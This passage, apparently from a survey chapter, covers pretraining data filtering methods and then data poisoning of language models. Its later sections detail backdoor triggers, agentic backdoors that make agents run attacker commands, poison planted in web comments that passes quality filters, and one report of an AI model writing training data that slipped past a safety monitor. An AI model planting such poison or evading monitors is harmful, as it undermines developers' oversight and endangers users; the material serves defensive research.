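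Grouping similar pages is another way to extend a few labels to a whole collection. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) arranges pages in a tree of clusters and has a language model rate a sample of 100 pieces of text from a cluster. If the sample is clearly good or clearly bad, the algorithm keeps or discards the whole cluster. Otherwise it splits the cluster and samples the parts. The language model rated fewer than 10% of the pieces, and models trained on the selected text scored 1% to 5% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on unfiltered text. The method matched or beat FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but the two used different language models as raters, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

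This filter comes closer to the semi-verified setting than most because it has a proof. If the tree can be cut into K clusters that are each mostly good or mostly bad, the number of ratings needed grows roughly in proportion to K, regardless of how many pages the clusters contain. However, the proof assumes the ratings are correct.

### Comparing the losses of two models

A developer can also score a page with two language models, one trained on curated text and one trained on ordinary text. A language model's loss on a page is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) starts with an ordinary model, trains a copy of it further on the target text, and scores each page by

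loss of the further-trained model − loss of the ordinary model.

It keeps the pages with the lowest scores, which are the pages that the extra training made easier to predict.

If the two models had learned p_ref and p_web exactly, this difference would equal −ln(p_ref(x)/p_web(x)) and would rank pages the same way as an ideal quality classifier. In practice the rankings differ, because a language model uses word order across a whole passage, while a simple classifier mostly counts words. Running two language models on every page also takes much more compute than running a simple classifier.

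Subtracting the ordinary model's loss corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose a repetitive advert has a loss of 2.0 per token under the ordinary model and 2.5 under the curated one, while an explanation has losses of 3.0 and 2.7. A filter that used only the curated model's loss would rank the advert higher. The two-model filter ranks the explanation higher because its difference is lower, at −0.3 compared with +0.5 for the advert. Li and colleagues tested filtering by a curated model's loss alone, using models with 1.4 billion parameters. It raised the score from 27.5 without a quality filter to 29.0, compared with 30.2 for their word-based classifier.

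### Does filtering find good pages or remove bad ones?

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether filtering works by making web text resemble the reference corpus. They trained models with 350 million parameters on different shares of a large web collection, using five reference corpora, and measured each model's accuracy on school science questions and its loss on the reference corpus.

Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy but didn't always reduce the loss on the reference corpus. For four of the five corpora, that loss fell at first and then rose as the filters got stricter, much as the distance did in the example with three kinds of page. For two of the corpora, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

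To find out why, they split one reference corpus into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the loss kept falling on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The filter was in effect also selecting from the reference corpus, favouring the documents least like ordinary web text, which were also the most similar to the test questions.

Models trained on web pages resampled to match the whole reference corpus predicted that corpus better than models trained on pages the classifier chose. They were less accurate on the science questions when the reference was a general set of instructions, but more accurate when it was the science questions themselves. Matching the reference corpus therefore helps when that corpus is the target, but a curated corpus is usually only a stand-in for the target.

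In another test, they made a large new "high-quality" corpus from the top 20% of web pages. They used it as the reference for a second classifier and kept the 1% of pages that scored highest. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new corpus itself. They conclude that filtered text can be better than the reference text even when the reference text is plentiful. However, this reference corpus was itself filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that web pages can be better training data than an equally large collection of carefully edited writing.

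Some differences the classifier learns are unrelated to quality. One reference corpus contained mostly short texts, and its classifier gave short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the researchers also trained the classifier on shorter web pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad pages, and they advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset. But their accuracy results often favoured keeping a very small share of the collection, so the results support removing bad pages better than they support avoiding tiny subsets. The experiments also didn't test the main drawback of strict filtering, which is that it can leave too little text to train a model without repetition. The web collection was so large that even the smallest share contained enough.

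### When bad text stops doing harm

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite situation, in which data are scarce and computing power is plentiful. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters. The loosest kept about half of the tokens, and the strictest, the full *DataComp-LM* procedure, kept 2.1%. They then trained models of several sizes on each version for many passes and measured the average loss on three collections of cleaner text.

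The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without any. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest loss. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, about 14 million tokens, so the researchers also tried training on 100 million tokens that passed that filter. Unfiltered text still gave a lower loss once the model was large enough and had trained for long enough.

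The researchers also added junk text to the training data. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models. Web pages with their words in random order eventually helped the model with 330 million parameters, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as original text. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers suggest that a large model can process bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to do so.

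The two studies are compatible because they limited different resources. Both include models of about 330 to 350 million parameters. Nait Saada and colleagues gave each model a fixed amount of training and an endless supply of fresh pages, so training on an advert meant not training on a more useful page. Mohri and colleagues fixed the supply of pages and allowed almost unlimited training, so removing a page meant training on the others more times. Both results are evidence against the idea that training text should look as much like a curated corpus as possible.

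For the largest models, whether filtering helps depends on how much computing power a developer has for each page. The larger the pool, the more passes a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens and about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion. From such results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the *DataComp-LM* pool would beat filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, although they cite a forecast of runs of about 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

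The estimate extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. It also compares unfiltered text only with RefinedWeb, a filter that consists mostly of hand-written rules and keeps 13% of the tokens, so it doesn't predict when unfiltered text would beat a quality classifier.

The move towards looser filters already appears at smaller scales. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) trained models on equal amounts of text filtered with different degrees of strictness, and Mohri and colleagues cite it as evidence that aggressive filtering can hurt. In Reflection's experiments, the best share of English web text to keep rose from 15% for the smallest models to 30% for the largest. For the even larger final model, Reflection kept 45% and repeated the better pages more often. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear link between computing power and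 the best share, possibly because their models never had to repeat text.

False statements are a different matter from junk. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough should learn the wrong answer, whatever its size. Mohri and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let P be the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, and let ρ be the fraction of wrong examples that a filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones it keeps. Filtering then reduces the loss on that question by

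−ln(P + (1 − P)·ρ).

If the filter keeps wrong examples half as often as right ones, the reduction is 0.05 when P is 0.9 and 0.60 when P is 0.1. If it keeps both equally often, ρ is 1 and the reduction is 0. This may happen with a quality classifier that responds mainly to style when false pages are well written.

To see how common false pages are, the researchers had a language model check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. This brief check of ordinary web text doesn't cover subjects on which somebody has deliberately published false pages.

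### Choosing between filtered datasets

Developers can also use trusted data to choose between filters. They build a version of the dataset with each filter, train a small model on each version in the same way, and compare the models on test questions with known answers. Li and colleagues organised *DataComp-LM* around this procedure, with a fixed training recipe for each model size and 53 tests. The FineWeb team chose each processing step in a similar way.

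Choosing among trained models by testing them on trusted examples is hypothesis selection. The learner measures each model's error directly, so the earlier bound on held-out error applies. For the 416 baseline experiments that Li and colleagues ran, about 2,270 independent test questions would be enough to choose a model within 10 percentage points of the best, with 99% confidence. Scoring pages with a classifier is not hypothesis selection and has no such guarantee, because the score measures how closely a page resembles the reference corpus, not what a model learns from the page.

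Classifiers and training runs work well together. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small language model, used training runs to choose the reference text for its classifier and then to check the pages the classifier selected. Training a new billion-parameter model for each check would have taken about 1,200 hours of processor time. The developers instead trained a nearly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate text, which took 110 hours. In a full comparison, models trained on the resulting English dataset averaged 45.9% on nine tests, compared with 44.6% for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3% for FineWeb before educational filtering.

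Differences this small are hard to establish. Under the same bound, it would take about 71,000 questions to guarantee that the model chosen from a pair scores within 1.3 percentage points of the better one, though testing both models on the same questions usually takes fewer.

The guarantee also covers only the models that the developers tested. They want to know which dataset will be best for a much larger model, and they can learn only from experience whether the ranking will carry over. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several model sizes. Results for models with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 400 million, 0.96 at 1.4 billion and 0.98 at 2.8 billion. These correlations are encouraging, but all the models were small by current standards, and Mohri and colleagues found that which dataset is best can change completely with enough training.

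The test questions must also stay separate from the data used to produce the candidates. When Nait Saada and colleagues used the science questions as the reference corpus, the resulting models scored highest on those same questions. That was useful for studying how filters work, but a developer who chose a filter this way would learn little about its value for anything else. Web pages in the training data can also contain test questions. Li and colleagues checked for this by removing text that overlapped with a widely used exam benchmark and retraining. The score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions probably didn't explain their results.

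## Does a curated reference corpus protect against poisoned web data?

Most bad web pages are bad by accident, and a quality classifier removes many of them. In *data poisoning*, somebody deliberately places text in the training data to change what the trained model does. Charikar and colleagues designed semi-verified learning for an adversary who may write most of the pool, and poisoners write a smaller share of the web than that. But the theorems limit the average error, so they may not protect a developer with a curated corpus against a poisoner who cares only about a few rare inputs.

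### Average error and rare inputs

| | Semi-verified theory | Poisoned web text |
|---|---|---|
| False data | Can be most of the pool | Can be a few millionths of it |
| Trusted data | Fair draws from p\* | Curated text that stands in for what the developer wants |
| Use of trusted data | Choosing between answers | Scoring web pages |
| Goal | Low average error on p\* | Safe behaviour, even on inputs that are rare under p\* |
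| Model | Mostly means and convex losses | Neural networks |

Suppose a poisoner controls 1.6 millionths of a training set, the rest comes from p\*, and only the poisoner's texts contain a certain phrase. Among texts with that phrase, the honest fraction α is zero, so the model learns how to continue the phrase entirely from the poisoner. A model that reproduced the training set perfectly would still be almost exactly right on average, because the set is within 1.6 millionths of p\* in total variation and the phrase almost never occurs under p\*.

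False statements work the same way. In Mohri and his co-authors' model, the result for a question depends on the share of relevant examples that are correct. A poisoner who picks an obscure subject can bring that share close to zero while α, the honest fraction of the whole dataset, stays close to 1. A large α therefore gives no assurance about any particular input.

### How few documents are enough

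In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

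The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Raising the clean fraction from 99.9965% to 99.99984% gave no protection, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

Souly and her co-authors found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

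Average damage from random corruption, by contrast, shrinks as the honest fraction of the data, α, grows. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when some of its training data is randomly corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, is roughly C·(1 − α)^a, where C is a constant and the exponent a depends on the model and how long it has trained.

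The figure of 250 documents isn't universal either. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb after poisoning 0.1% of it, about half a million documents. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The attack succeeded if the agent produced the attacker's chosen command when a trigger appeared.

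| Model size | Trigger already present in the user's request | Trigger the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages are the shares of test prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. When Hu and his co-authors cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the largest model produced it on only 1.4% of prompts with the inserted trigger, in a single training run. Teaching a model to run an attacker's command while otherwise working normally therefore seems to take many more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish. But even the heavily poisoned training sets were 99.9% clean.

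### What the filters caught

Both experiments put the poisoned data directly into the final training set. A real attacker would first have to get it past the developer's filters.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text in the comment sections of ordinary websites would pass training-data filters. Without posting anything on live sites, they copied pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

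| Step | Share that passes | Left from a million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted text survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Each percentage is a share of the pages that passed the previous step, so 47.1% is not the share of all poisoned pages that reach the training set. The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that still contained the planted text after conversion, and the whole process let through about 0.13% of crawled pages.

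Even 0.13% may be too high, because the calculation counts every page with comments as open to an attacker. The same researchers found in a separate count that only 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Other developers' filters may give different results. Still, 0.13% of Common Crawl would be about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

The quality classifier gave little protection here. It passed 47.1% of the pages that reached it, so an attacker would need only about twice as many pages. The filters also showed little sign of reacting to the planted text itself. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for altered pages, a difference that Graf and her co-authors did not consider significant. One page passed with a planted comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia.

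A quality classifier did much better against the poison in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which was meant to help dataset owners find out whether somebody had trained a model on their data. The poisoned texts taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. The classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality.

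The two results are consistent because a quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles text that its developers chose as good. The texts in *Winter Soldier* were strings of barely connected words, which do not resemble an encyclopedia article or a helpful answer. Graf's planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words of ordinary English, and the classifier scored each page as a whole, so most of the scored text was the original page. The two filters also used different classifiers and cutoffs, but neither checked whether a statement was true.

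An experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz supports this explanation. They rewrote pages in Wikipedia's style, which would have left any false statements in place, and the average score rose in all 26 subject areas they examined. They didn't test poisoned pages, but their results show that a high score is weak evidence that a page is safe.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which works as another filter. Rewriting removes strange text much more reliably than plausible falsehoods. In Graf and her co-authors' tests, random characters survived rewriting in 1.2% of documents, while a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

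Filters can also fail when an attack needs few documents, even if they catch nearly all the poisoned ones. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who can place 25,000 still succeeds. Hu and his co-authors conclude that filters would need to catch almost every poisoned document. Screening for harmful content can fail too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model, given many attempts, wrote training data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misaligned.

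### When clean data strengthen the poison

A developer who can't remove every poisoned example might try to dilute them with trusted data. In earlier studies, clean data weakened the poison, made little difference or confined its effect to inputs with the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data turned a weak poison into a strong one.

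Their simplest experiment used a small network that could already classify handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7.

The researchers repeated the training with 9,000 correctly labeled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4. The network now classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s, but almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

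Every poisoned image shows a digit from 0 to 4 and has the patch, so either feature could explain the label 7. Clean images of the same digits aren't labeled 7, which leaves the patch as the explanation. When the researchers instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the error rate fell to 6.2%. The increase therefore came from the contrast between clean and poisoned images of the same digits, not from the amount of clean data.

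Clarke and his co-authors found the same effect in a language model with 8 billion parameters. They told a copy of the model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up habits from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote it. Training on these lists alone had no visible effect. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

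Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so more training doesn't explain the change. In training sets of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

A simple regression model reproduces this pattern. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

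Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones in task and format. Training tends to keep a model close to its starting point, and the constants a and c describe how strongly this limits what the model learns about the task and the trigger, respectively.

Clarke and his co-authors use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, these values give:

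| Clean examples | Match q | L |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000, unrelated | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000, closely matched | 1 | 0.63 |
| 100,000, closely matched | 1 | 0.76 |

The experiments roughly agree. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. In another test, the poison was examples of cheating on small tasks. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of prompts with the trigger. When clean data was added, the rate was 15.7% with closely matched data, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

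A developer who mixes trusted examples into the training data may supply the contrast that ties a hidden behaviour to its trigger, because trusted examples often closely match the rest of the data. A semi-verified learner avoids this problem if it uses its trusted examples only to choose between finished candidates. Because the contrast can come from other data, a developer also can't judge a suspicious dataset by training a model on that dataset alone.

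These results don't show that clean data is generally harmful. Apart from the digit reader, Clarke and his co-authors fine-tuned two small language models on poison they had built themselves. When poisoned examples became very rare, adding more clean ones weakened the effect again. They didn't test pretraining. The web already supplies enormous amounts of ordinary text for contrast in that setting, so adding a curated corpus would probably change little.

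### What curated data can still do

A developer can reject text because of where it comes from, without having to recognise the poison in it. Graf and her co-authors suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. They haven't tested these measures, but removing all comments would clearly block poison posted in comments, which is the route they studied. They also found that the route matters a great deal, since none of the advertisers' text they looked for reached the plain text that developers train on.

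But a respected source isn't necessarily secure. Souly et al. cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier version of the same training dataset. Wikipedia is also a common reference corpus, so an attacker might alter the trusted data as well as the untrusted pool.

Datasets that consist of links have a further weakness, because the content behind a link can change after publication. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of one large image dataset in this way would cost about $60. Checking the content against a saved copy or digital fingerprint of the original would reveal such a change, but not poison that was there from the start.

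The evidence is mixed on whether training later stages on trusted text protects against poisoned data. Souly and her co-authors gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Graf and her co-authors trained models on text that favoured one company over another. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on the same clean data, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones.

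Hu and his co-authors found the opposite trend with size, and their backdoor hardly weakened. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. A likely reason for the difference is that the bias towards a company affected answers generally, while the backdoor appeared only with a trigger. Clean text can correct a general tendency, but it contains few or no examples of what to do when the trigger appears.

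Even general tendencies may be hard to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models resist further training and drift back towards behaviour they learned in pretraining. Many developers now give high-quality text more weight towards the end of pretraining, but Hu and his co-authors note that nobody knows how well poison survives that stage.

**Testing the finished model.** Trusted test questions can reveal a change that affects ordinary inputs. Graf and her co-authors measured the bias towards a company with only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies. Ordinary tests are much less useful against a backdoor, because random tests would almost never include a rare trigger. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and without the trigger they produced the attacker's command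 in at most 0.06% of samples. A developer choosing between these models by benchmark score could easily pick a poisoned one.

Tests can work better if the developer knows something about where the suspicious data came from. In the cheating experiment by Clarke and his co-authors, a prompt that only resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the exact trigger and 5.0% for the original model. A developer could therefore test a model on prompts that imitate the format of each training source, as well as on ordinary questions. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), whose poison in *Phantom Transfer* survived 11 defences that work on the data, also recommend examining the model after training.

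For agents, Hu and his co-authors place more trust in checks during use, such as limiting what the agent may do and asking a person to approve risky commands. They didn't measure how well these checks work. Unlike data curation, though, a check on commands doesn't depend on anyone having found the poison, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger is.
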